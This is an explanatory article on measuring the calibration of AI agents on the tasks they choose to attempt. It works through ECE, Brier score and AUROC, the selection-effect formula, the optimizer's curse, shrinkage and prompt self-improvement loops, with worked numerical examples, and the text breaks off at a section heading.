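# Calibration of AI agents on the tasks they choose to attempt

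## The question and the measures it needs

An AI agent is a system, usually running on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files and running programs, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Many agents can also state a probability that they will complete a task. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the agent succeeds. A calibrated agent completes 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. If an agent uses these estimates to choose its tasks, people see results only from the tasks it chose, and its estimates may be more or less accurate on those tasks than on all the tasks it could have attempted.

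Suppose a software team offers a coding agent 100 repair jobs. The agent reads each bug report, states a probability that it can fix the bug, and takes every job it rates at 50% or higher. It rates 60 jobs at 85% and the other 40 at 30%, so it takes the first 60. It completes 45 of them, or 75%. The team expected 85%, so it concludes that the agent overstates its chances by ten points.

An evaluator who made the same agent attempt all 100 jobs would instead find it perfectly calibrated on average. The agent would fix 18 of the 40 jobs it had declined, which is 45% compared with the 30% it stated. That would bring its total to 63 successes in 100, matching its mean stated probability of 63%. The averages match because the agent's overconfidence on the jobs it chooses cancels its underconfidence on the jobs it declines.

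Both verdicts are correct, but they apply to different sets of jobs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call calibration a "population-level property", meaning that it belongs to a group of predictions and so can change when the group changes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the medical example of a predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to move the overall error much. The coding agent is unusual because it chooses the group itself, using the same number that is being tested for calibration.

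The 100 jobs are the task pool, and the 60 are the accepted tasks. Coverage, the share of the pool that the agent accepts, is 60%. Only a deliberate audit would show that 18 of the declined jobs were fixable.

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, used for program repair at Google, in which a language model predicts from a bug's title and description whether a repair attempt would succeed. If the predicted probability falls below a threshold, the system makes no attempt. The paper measures success only on the bugs and patches that the system lets through, because the system is meant to avoid wasting the time of the developers who review them.

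### The measures, worked on ten tasks

In a smaller example, an agent states a confidence for each of ten tasks, then attempts them all and completes four.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus the actual success rate. Mean confidence is (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.56 and the success rate is 0.40, so the gap is +0.16. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a paper on medical risk models, calls agreement between these two averages "mean calibration" and ranks it the least strict of four levels. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the averages, as they do in the 100 repair jobs.

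Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling across groups. In the standard version, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, the evaluator sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the distances with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

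ECE = Σ (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|

With one bin for each confidence level in the table, this is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. ECE is never smaller than the absolute size of the overall gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With all ten tasks in a single bin, it drops to 0.16, the size of the overall gap. Finer bins can leave too few cases in each. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a nine-case example in which going from five bins to ten leaves half the bins empty and two with a single case each.

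The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. A success at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. The ten squared differences add up to 2.92, so the score is 0.292. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, point out that the score splits into a squared calibration error and a second term for "sharpness", which reflects how far the forecasts separate likely successes from unlikely ones. Here the squared calibration error is 0.4 × 0.40² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.067. The other 0.225 would remain if the agent replaced each stated probability with the true success rate of its group. An agent that said 0.4 every time would score 0.24. The agent in the table has some information about which tasks are easier, but its miscalibration raises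 its score by more than that information lowers it.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks that will succeed. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes AUROC as the share of pairs in which the completed task had higher confidence than the failed one, counting every possible pairing and giving half credit for ties. With four successes and six failures, there are 24 pairs. The agent's confidence puts 11 in the right order, ties on 8 and gets 5 wrong, so AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

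AUROC depends only on the order of the stated numbers. If the agent added 0.05 to each one, AUROC would stay at 0.625 while the gap grew to +0.21. Good discrimination therefore doesn't imply good calibration, or vice versa. For the same ten outcomes, an agent that says 0.95 on the four tasks it will complete and 0.85 on the six it will fail has an AUROC of 1, but a gap of +0.49 and an ECE of 0.53. An agent that says 0.40 on all ten has a gap and an ECE of zero, but an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every task the same number.

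Whether poor calibration or poor ranking is worse for an agent that picks its work depends on how the threshold for attempting a task is set. Cambronero and colleagues argue that strict calibration is not essential for abstention, provided the model gives higher scores to bugs that are more likely to be fixed. That is right when someone can set the threshold from past outcomes. For the agent with perfect ranking, a cut-off at 0.9 would select exactly the four good tasks. The argument fails when the threshold is based on the stakes. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, a task is worth attempting when its probability of success is above 0.5. Under that rule, the same agent attempts all ten tasks and fails six, while the agent that always reports 0.40 attempts none and loses nothing.

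### What "worse on the tasks it selected" can mean

If the agent in the table accepts only the tasks it rates at 0.5 or more, it attempts six and completes three. Whether its confidence is "worse" on those six depends on the comparison.

One way to compare the accepted tasks with the whole pool is by the average gap between confidence and success. On the six accepted tasks, mean confidence is 0.80 and the success rate is 0.50, so the gap is +0.30. The gap on the whole pool is +0.16, and the difference of 0.14 is the selection effect. A customer who adds up what an agent promised and what it delivered is measuring the gap on accepted tasks. The size of the selection effect depends heavily on the calibration slope, which is how much the actual success rate rises when stated confidence rises by one unit.

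Another comparison uses expected calibration error (ECE) computed over accepted tasks only, as defined in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024). The ECE is 0.30 on the six accepted tasks and 0.20 on all ten.

A stricter comparison holds stated confidence fixed. For example, it compares the agent's success rate on accepted tasks it rated at 0.9 with its success rate on all tasks it rated at 0.9. In the ten-task set these rates are equal, because the agent accepted every task it rated at 0.9. When acceptance depends only on stated confidence and random chance, selection changes the mix of confidence levels but not the expected success rate at each level. That rate can fall only if acceptance also depends on something else. Fisch and colleagues use this conditional rate to define selective calibration, requiring that P(success | confidence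 = p, accepted) equal p at every confidence level that occurs among the accepted cases.

The length of a bug report could be this "something else". In this example, an agent rates 60 of 100 jobs at 0.9 and could complete 51 of them, or 85%. It rates the other 40 at 0.5 and could complete only 8. It declines all of those 40, and from the 60 it takes only the 40 with short bug reports. Short reports leave out details that a repair needs, so it completes 32 of the 40, or 80%. The three invented cases are below, with the value on the whole pool before the arrow and the value on accepted tasks after it.

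| Case | Average gap | ECE | Success rate at the highest stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks | +0.16 → +0.30 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| 100 jobs, choice by confidence alone | 0 → +0.10 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| 100 jobs, choice also by report length | +0.15 → +0.10 | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.85 → 0.80 |

So the comparisons can disagree in either direction. In the middle row, the average gap gets worse while ECE improves, because the largest errors were on the declined jobs. In the bottom row, both averages improve because the agent declined the jobs it had overrated most, but a stated 90% is less reliable on the accepted jobs than across the pool. Anyone who claims that an agent is "less calibrated on the work it accepts" needs to say which comparison they used.

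None of these is the same as a lower success rate on accepted tasks, the quantity behind the risk-coverage curves of the classification literature. Zollo and colleagues give a case where selection improves calibration but lowers accuracy. Among cases with a stated confidence of 0.7, a selector could reject those that are right 99% of the time and keep those that are right 70% of the time.

ECE is biased upward in small samples, which can distort the comparison because the accepted set is smaller than the pool. The distances it averages are never negative, so chance variation inside a bin can only raise them on average. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE for this reason, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that fewer cases per bin make the bias larger. For example,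 suppose an agent rates every task at 0.8 and has an 80% chance of success on each. Its measured ECE will average about 0.03 on 100 tasks and about 0.06 on 25 accepted tasks, even though it is perfectly calibrated on both. The signed gap does not have this bias, though it is also noisier in a small sample.

Van Calster and colleagues define "strong calibration" as predictions matching observed rates for every possible combination of predictor values. An agent with that property would stay calibrated on the tasks it accepts, under any acceptance rule that used only those values. But Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration a utopian goal, so calibration on accepted tasks has to be measured rather than assumed.

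### Confidence before and after the attempt

Everything so far concerns in-advance confidence, the probability of success an agent states before it starts. An agent can also state after-the-fact confidence, once it has finished and can inspect its work. Psychologists make the same distinction. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, separate prospective judgments, such as a prediction of success, from retrospective ones, such as confidence in a choice already made. For language models, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguish P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, from P(True), the probability that a specific answer is correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, generalise P(IK) to multi-step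 tasks as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed" given the information available when the question is asked.

An agent's confidence before an attempt and its confidence afterward estimate different quantities. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the first as P(success | task) and the second as P(success | task, reasoning, answer). Suppose an agent would fix a certain bug in 12 of 20 independent runs. Before any run, its estimate should be 0.6. After a failed run, an agent that spots the fault should give an estimate near zero, and after a good run, one near one. Both estimates can be calibrated, but chance within the run limits how well the first can discriminate between successes and failures.

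Only in-advance confidence can guide the choice to start a task, because after-the-fact confidence does not exist until the agent has spent the time and money and run whatever risk the attempt carries. After-the-fact confidence can guide the later decision to submit the work or hold it back. Cambronero and colleagues use both decisions in sequence. One model call screens bugs before the repair agent runs, and a separate check screens the patches it produces. The patches that reach a developer have then passed two filters, and overconfidence measured on those patches could come from either. Declined tasks have no after-the-fact confidence, since there is no finished work to rate.

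A reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it replies, can solve a short task in full before stating its "prediction", in which case the estimate is not truly made in advance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set the reasoning budget to zero on single-step tasks to prevent this. Kaddour and colleagues let their estimating agent read the code repository but block it from changing files or running anything.

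The question also has to be about the agent's own chance of success. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feasibility, which depends only on the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent. No agent can recover eleven records if only five ever existed, but when a recovery is possible and difficult, one agent may succeed where another fails. An agent asked about success may instead estimate feasibility. If it answers 95% and then fails, it can be scored as overconfident even though it was right that the task was possible.

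## Theory: when choosing by confidence makes calibration worse

Choosing tasks by confidence does not by itself make an agent miscalibrated. If its stated probabilities match its success rate at every level of confidence, they also match on the tasks it accepts, however high it sets the threshold. Selection changes the overconfidence gap only when calibration error already varies across confidence levels, because the agent then accepts tasks from some levels and declines tasks from others.

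To prove this, let C be the stated confidence, let Y = 1 mean that the agent would complete the task, and let A = 1 mean that it accepts. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y=1 | C=c, A=1) = P(Y=1 | C=c) × P(A=1 | Y=1, C=c) / P(A=1 | C=c)

Suppose the agent accepts tasks based only on its stated confidence and perhaps on unrelated chance, such as a coin toss for tasks near the threshold. Then, among tasks with confidence c, it is as likely to accept one it would complete as one it would fail. The two acceptance probabilities in the fraction are therefore equal and cancel, leaving P(Y=1 | C=c), the success rate at that confidence in the whole pool. If that rate equals c at each confidence level, the agent is also calibrated at each level on the tasks it accepts, and its gap on those tasks is zero.

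An agent that is calibrated on average over a pool of tasks can become miscalibrated when it chooses among them by confidence. The agent with 100 repair jobs was calibrated on average but not at either confidence level, so declining the lower-confidence group changed its calibration gap.

### The calibration slope

How much the gap changes depends on how fast success rises with confidence. Suppose that tasks with confidence c succeed at a rate of a + bc, where b is the calibration slope. On any set of tasks that the agent picks by confidence alone,

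gap = mean c − (a + b × mean c) = (1 − b) × mean c − a

Subtracting the pool's gap from the gap on accepted tasks removes a:

selection effect = (1 − b) × (mean c on accepted tasks − mean c on the pool)

An agent that accepts every task above a confidence threshold has higher mean confidence on its accepted tasks than on the pool, so the sign of the selection effect depends on the slope b. The effect is positive if b is below 1, zero if b is 1, and negative if b is above 1. The constant a affects the gap but not the selection effect. For example, an agent whose confidence is ten points too high on every task has a slope of 1, so its gap is 0.10 both on the pool and on any tasks it picks by confidence.

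For a given slope, a choosier agent has a larger selection effect. Suppose an agent's confidence c is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and its success rate at each level is 0.2 + 0.6c. Its mean confidence and mean success rate across all tasks are both 0.5, so it is calibrated on average. If it accepts only tasks with confidence above 0.5, its mean confidence on them is 0.75 and it succeeds 65% of the time, a gap of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.9, its mean confidence is 0.95 and its success rate is 77%, a gap of 0.18. The stricter threshold gives the customer a higher success rate on accepted tasks but makes the agent's stated confidence less accurate.

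The three agents below each face 50 tasks they rate high and 50 they rate low, and each accepts only the high group.

| Agent | Confidence (high, low) | Success rate (high, low) | Slope | Gap on pool | Gap on accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated at both levels | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence too spread out | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Confidence too bunched | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.2 | 1.75 | +0.15 | 0 |

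Suppose an evaluator has both agents attempt all 100 tasks. The evaluator expects 60 successes from the spread-out agent and gets 60, but expects 70 from the bunched agent and gets 55, and so judges only the bunched agent overconfident. A customer who sees only accepted work expects 45 successes from each agent. The customer gets 35 from the spread-out agent and 45 from the bunched one, and so judges only the spread-out agent overconfident. The spread-out agent's confidence is too extreme to quote to a customer, but it is still useful for choosing tasks, because it raises the success rate from 60% to 70%.

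A positive selection effect can reduce an underconfident agent's average error. Suppose an agent rates half its tasks at 0.8 and half at 0.4, and succeeds at rates of 0.85 and 0.65 respectively. The gap on the pool is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. The slope is 0.5, so accepting only the high group adds 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.10 and leaves a gap of −0.05. The agent's average error shrinks from 15 points to 5. Reports of a selection effect should therefore include the gap on the pool.

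Success rates seldom rise in a straight line with confidence, but for a threshold rule the formula holds for any curve if b is the difference in success rate between the accepted and declined groups divided by the difference in their mean confidence. In the ten-task example, the six accepted tasks have mean confidence 0.80 and success rate 0.50, and the four declined tasks have 0.20 and 0.25, so b is 0.25 / 0.60 = 0.42. Mean confidence is 0.24 higher on the accepted tasks than in the whole pool, so the selection effect is (1 − 0.42) × 0.24 = 0.14. Calculating b requires a success rate for the declined group, which an auditor can get only through forced attempts, in which the agent tries the declined tasks anyway.

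### Why noise pulls the slope below 1

Random error in an agent's estimates is enough to produce a slope below 1, through regression to the mean. Suppose the true chances of success in a pool average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the agent's confidence equals the true chance plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both follow a normal distribution, the slope is the share of the variation in confidence that comes from the tasks themselves:

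b = 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.69

Tasks that this agent rates at 0.8 succeed at a rate of 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.74, and tasks it rates at 0.4 succeed at a rate of 0.46. More tasks in the pool have a true chance near 0.7 than near 0.9, so an estimate of 0.8 is more often too high than too low. The normal distribution is an approximation, since probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the distribution's exact shape.

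A slope can also exceed 1. For a straight-line relationship, the slope equals the correlation between confidence and the true chance, multiplied by the spread of the true chances and divided by the spread of confidence. An agent that ranks tasks well but keeps its confidence within a narrow band will have a steep slope. The agent that gives 0.95 to the four tasks it will complete and 0.85 to the six it will fail is an extreme case, with a slope of 10. Its gap is +0.49 on the pool and −0.05 if it accepts only the tasks it rates at 0.95. Noise flattens the slope and bunching steepens it, so we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger in a particular AI agent.

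### Taking the most promising task

When an agent picks the one task it rates highest from a list, the result tends to fall short of its estimate, because the top-rated task tends to have a favourable error in its estimate as well as a good true value. J. Richard Harrison and James March analysed this disappointment in 1984, and James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. In the related winner's curse, the bidder with the most inflated estimate tends to win.

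Suppose an agent has several tasks, each with a true chance of success of 0.6, and attempts the one with the highest estimate. Its estimates carry independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. For two tasks, the average distance between the estimates is 2 × 0.1 / √π = 0.113. The higher estimate lies half that distance above their midpoint, which averages 0.6, so it overstates the chance by about 0.06 on average. The overstatement is about 0.12 with five tasks and 0.15 with ten, and it grows slowly after that. The essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at around two standard deviations for 30 options, which here would be 0.20, so the agent would announce an 80% chance and succeed 60% of the time.

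These figures agree with the selection-effect formula. The agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, so success does not rise with confidence and the slope is zero. The entire gap between the top estimate and the average estimate is therefore overstatement.

Real tasks differ in their true values, and the curse weakens as those differences grow. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) gives figures for three options with true values set steadily further apart. All amounts except the probabilities are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

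| Separation between true values | Expected overstatement | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original paper put the overstatement at only 0.22 for a separation of one standard deviation, because of an error in the simulation. With the corrected figure, an agent whose errors have a standard deviation of ten points, and whose tasks differ by ten points, picks the best task 73% of the time but still overestimates the task it picks by more than five points on average.

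In *Valuing Winners*, a study of randomized experiments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two errors. An estimate can overstate the value of the selected option, or it can overstate the value of the best option available. The difference between the two errors is regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. For example, an agent rates its chance of success on a task at 0.75 and takes it. The true chance is 0.60, while the best task available has a true chance of 0.70. The agent's estimate is 0.15 too high for the selected task and 0.05 too high for the best one, so its regret is 0.10. Calibration on accepted tasks concerns the 0.15, since the agent will attempt the task it selected and nobody will see how it would have done on the other.

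The estimates in these examples can be right on average for every task and still wrong on average for the chosen one because they are unbiased but not calibrated. Unbiased means that if the agent estimated the same task many times with fresh errors, the estimates would average out to the true chance. Calibrated means that the tasks that received a given estimate have true chances that average out to that estimate. A reader's reply to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage in which Smith and Winkler call this issue "proper conditioning". Because the agent knows its estimates but not the true chances when it decides, only calibration ensures that the chosen task's estimate is right on average.

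A threshold produces the same bias, even without any comparison between tasks, when most of the pool lies below it. Suppose every task has a true chance of success of 0.40, the agent's errors again have a standard deviation of 0.1, and it accepts any task it rates above 0.50. It then accepts only the tasks it overrates by more than one standard deviation. These make up 16% of the pool, and the agent overrates them by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. Its stated confidence on accepted tasks therefore averages 55%, but it completes 40% of them, although its gap on the pool is zero.

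### Shrinkage, and what a wrong prior does

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with prior knowledge about tasks of the same kind. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

adjusted confidence = m + b × (raw estimate − m)

where m is the average true chance in the pool and b is the slope of the raw estimates. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate toward the mean. In the pool with a mean of 0.6 and a slope of 0.69, a raw 0.9 becomes 0.81. When all tasks are equally good, b is zero, every estimate becomes 0.6, and there is no overstatement left. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that both the 2006 paper and an overlapping one the blogger published a year later use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which learns the spread of the true values from the group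 of estimates itself.

Shrinkage works because the adjusted number equals the success rate among tasks with that raw estimate. The new slope is 1, so the proof at the start of the section applies, and the agent stays calibrated at any threshold. It also stays calibrated when it takes the top task out of ten, provided the confidences on the other nine carry no further information about the chosen one. If the same misreading of a client's codebase inflates all ten estimates, adjusting each one separately won't remove the shared error.

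When every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage preserves their order, so an agent that takes only its top task makes the same choice with a lower forecast. Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose that, in the same pool, the agent rates an unfamiliar task at 0.85 with an error of 0.20 and a familiar one at 0.80 with an error of 0.05. The slope is 0.36 for the unfamiliar task and 0.90 for the familiar one. Shrinkage therefore lowers the estimates to 0.69 and 0.78 respectively, so the agent should take the familiar task.

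All this depends on the prior. An agent could learn m and b from its own record, but that record may come from work unlike the tasks it now faces. If the agent assumes a mean of m′ instead of m, every adjusted estimate is off by (1 − b) × (m′ − m). Suppose the record comes from well-kept repositories where the average chance of success was 0.6, and a new client's tasks average 0.4. The agent will overstate its chance on every task by 0.31 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06. Because this error is the same on accepted and declined tasks, the selection effect is still zero, but the gap is not.

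If an agent misjudges its noise and shrinks its estimates by a factor b′ when the right factor is b, the adjusted estimates have a slope of b/b′. An agent that underestimates its noise and uses 0.9 in place of 0.69 ends up with a slope of 0.77, so part of the curse remains. One that overestimates its noise and uses 0.5 has a slope of 1.38, and its estimates for the tasks it accepts will be too low relative to its average error on the pool.

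In the simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), ordinary Bayesian shrinkage was the best available method when the prior exactly matched the true distribution. When the prior mean stayed at zero while the true mean rose, shrinkage corrected too much and its results got worse, while those of the uncorrected estimate improved. The paper's hybrid method beat the uncorrected estimate across the range of means, but ordinary shrinkage beat the hybrid when the prior was nearly right. Berman and colleagues reached a compatible result for experiments. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed greatly, while cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose and to evaluate, did best when they were similar.

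### A test in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested some of the theory's numerical predictions on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites. The loop scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. Hu and Tang also measured performance on 600 items held out from the selection. A rewrite's gain on the small set corresponds to the confidence of an agent that picks tasks, and its gain on the held-out items corresponds to the agent's success rate.

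Their formula for the overstatement of the best candidate has the same structure as the selection effect. It multiplies (1 − h²) by the expected gap between the top measured score and the candidates' average. Here h² is the share of variation in the measured scores that reflects real differences between candidates, so it plays the same role as the calibration slope. A second calculation covers the acceptance step. If a rewrite's true effect is a harm equal in size to the measurement error e, the loop accepts it only after a lucky measurement, which overstates the rewrite's effect by about 1.53e on average.

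Most proposals were harmful. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence starting instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction they would replace. When the loop used 16 test items, the measured gain for changes accepted in the first round exceeded the held-out gain by an average of 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. With 256 items, the average excess was 0.1 points and the model predicted 1.3. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. With 16 items, the model predicted 5.9 points in one setting where the observed excess was 1.9, and 7.0 in another where it was 12.9, though each comparison is based on only four to six accepted changes.

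By the end of a run, the score the loop used to make its choices exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In some runs, all of the reported progress was an artefact. Hu and Tang restarted loops from an instruction that already worked well, using 16 items and two classification tasks. In the four runs they had planned for each task, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0.

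Across 151 runs with 16 items, shrinking each accepted gain largely removed the mean overstatement but left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points in individual settings. All the candidates in a round compete against the same current instruction, so their measured gains share any error in its score, and shrinkage toward the group's mean can't detect that error. Hu and Tang also tried a Bayesian acceptance rule with a prior from earlier pilot runs. On school mathematics problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run, the rule ended 5.7 points below simply keeping whatever scored better. Over all four settings it ended 2.1 points below, which could be chance (p = 0.06).

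These loops select instructions by test scores rather than tasks by stated confidence, and they reuse the same test items every round, which the basic formula does not cover. They are still good evidence that selecting on noisy estimates produces overstatement of about the predicted size. The evidence that a Bayesian correction improves the choices themselves is much weaker.

### Errors that are not noise

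When errors are random, a second, independent estimate of the chosen task removes the winner's curse, because its error had no influence on the choice. This doesn't work for systematic error, which recurs in the second estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a predictive model can be accurate overall and stable across samples and still badly overstate the results of the actions it recommends. The bias equals the model's average error on the chosen actions, and optimization favours actions whose results the model overestimates.

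In the simplest example, the outcome rises in a straight line as the treatment size goes from 0 to just below 1, then drops steeply to zero at 1. If the outcome peaks at 1 when the treatment size is 0.98, a straight line fitted to unlimited data has a mean squared error of less than 0.007. But the line puts the best treatment size at exactly 1, with a predicted outcome of 0.99, where the true outcome is zero. Using separate data for choosing and for evaluating doesn't help, because the same line would fit both samples.

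Bastani and colleagues count such a model as well calibrated because it is accurate on the historical data. This is a looser standard than calibration at every level. The line is miscalibrated at exactly the predictions that guide the choice, so the example does not contradict the proof. It does show that a good overall calibration score can hide a large error on the chosen tasks. Suppose an agent is perfectly calibrated on 980 tasks, all rated 0.95 or lower, and rates another 20 at 0.99 but would complete only ten of those. Its expected calibration error over all 1,000 tasks is about 0.01. If it accepts only tasks rated above 0.95, the gap between its confidence and its success rate on accepted tasks is 0.49.

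Bastani and colleagues also showed the problem in a realistic simulation of assigning refugees to cities, modelled on published work. They designed it so that no assignment could produce higher expected employment than random assignment. The usual method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignment and to estimate its benefit, still estimated gains of around 60%. They also found 55 papers in one management journal that reported benefits from data-driven decisions. Of these, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation, and seven of those 53 cited the calibration of their predictions to justify it.

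### Choosing by more than confidence

An agent may also consider pay, deadlines or the type of task when it chooses, and the proof then fails at the step where the acceptance probabilities cancel. If pay influences acceptance and also predicts success among tasks with the same confidence, the agent will be more likely to accept either the tasks it would fail or the ones it would complete.

Suppose an agent states 0.8 for 100 tasks. Half are easy and succeed at 0.9, and half are hard and succeed at 0.7, so it completes 80 of the 100 and is perfectly calibrated. The hard tasks pay more, and the agent takes only those. It completes 35 of 50, or 70%, against a stated 80%. Its mean confidence on accepted tasks is the same as on the pool, so the formula with the slope gives a selection effect of zero. The actual effect is +0.10. A complete formula needs a second term:

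selection effect = (1 − b) × (mean c on accepted tasks − mean c on the pool) + average over accepted tasks of (pool success rate at c − accepted success rate at c)

The first term measures the change in the mix of confidence levels, and the second measures the change in success at a fixed level. They can have opposite signs. In the earlier example of the agent that prefers short bug reports, the slope is 1.625 and mean confidence rises from 0.74 to 0.90, so the first term is −0.10. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the success rate falls from 0.85 on the pool to 0.80 on the accepted jobs, so the second term is +0.05 and the total is −0.05.

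Choosing tasks by pay doesn't harm calibration if the agent's stated confidence already accounts for how pay relates to success. If the agent had stated 0.9 for the easy tasks and 0.7 for the hard ones, it could have chosen by pay and remained calibrated. The agent needs to be calibrated only within the groups that its choice distinguishes. This is a weaker requirement than Van Calster and colleagues' strong calibration, which covers every combination of predictors. Researchers have also built selectors that reject cases specifically to keep the remaining ones calibrated.

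The overstatement does not always lead to a worse choice. Suppose an easy task pays $100 on success and a hard one $200, with nothing for failure. The agent expects to earn $80 on average from an easy task and $160 from a hard one, while the true averages are $90 and $140. It is right to take the hard task, but it overstates its expected income by $20. If the hard task paid only $120, the same overconfidence would lead the agent to choose the wrong task. It would expect $96 from the hard task and take it, although the true average would be $84, compared with $90 for the easy one.

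High pay can also draw an agent toward tasks it thinks it will probably fail, which reverses the direction of the effect. If the spread-out agent's low-rated tasks paid enough, it would take those instead of the high-rated ones. It would state a confidence of 0.3 on them and succeed half the time. Its mean confidence on accepted tasks would be below its mean for the whole pool, so a slope under 1 would make it look underconfident.

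### Agents that disagree about what works

The optimizer's curse assumes an agent that ignores the noise in its own estimates. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) reaches a similar result for agents that handle evidence correctly but start with different beliefs. Each agent chooses the action it thinks most likely to succeed, so it is more likely to choose an action whose chances it overestimates than one whose chances it underestimates. This makes it overoptimistic, on average, about the action it chooses, even if its beliefs about all the available actions are unbiased.

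Suppose two repair agents can each use method A or method B, and both methods work 60% of the time. The first agent believes that A works 80% of the time and B 40%. The second believes the reverse. Each agent's estimates average 60%, which is the true rate. But each picks the method it rates higher, so it expects to succeed 80% of the time and succeeds 60% of the time. Each also expects to outperform the other, because it believes the other's method works only 40% of the time. Van den Steen derives this expectation of outperforming others from the same mechanism.

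Whether "rational" is the right word depends on whether rational agents can start with different beliefs. Many economic models assume that rational agents share a common prior and differ only in what they have since learned. Under that assumption, the disagreement between the two repair agents would be evidence, and each would have to revise its estimates on learning the other's. Van den Steen lets the priors differ, so each agent can regard the other as mistaken. Different priors seem a reasonable assumption for AI agents built from different training data.

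Shrinkage corrects an agent that has left out its prior, but the first repair agent's 80% already includes its prior, so the agent has no reason, from what it knows, to adjust it. Someone with records of many agents and methods could see that favourite methods succeed less often than their users predict, and correct for it. People seem to need this kind of outside correction too. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if unaware that overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it.

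An agent may learn less from its own failures than it should. Van den Steen (2002), in *Skill or Luck?*, argues that agents with differing priors blame bad luck for their failures more than an outsider would, and that such biases hinder learning. Suppose a repair fails if the method is unsound or if the test system has an unrelated fault, which happens 10% of the time. The agent gives its method a 90% chance of being sound, and an outsider gives it 70%. After a failure, by Bayes' rule, the agent puts the chance of a test-system fault at 53%, while the outsider puts it at 27%.

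## Selective classification: error and calibration on accepted cases

A classifier that may decline to answer is the simplest system that chooses which cases to attempt, and researchers have studied such classifiers since the 1950s. In most experiments the model answers every case, and the evaluator then works out which answers it would have withheld at a given confidence threshold. Unlike the repair agent's customer, the evaluator therefore knows how the declined cases turned out, and can measure calibration on both the accepted cases and the whole pool. The model usually gives its confidence with or after its answer, so most of this evidence concerns something closer to after-the-fact confidence than to the in-advance confidence an agent needs when it chooses tasks.

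### The reject rule

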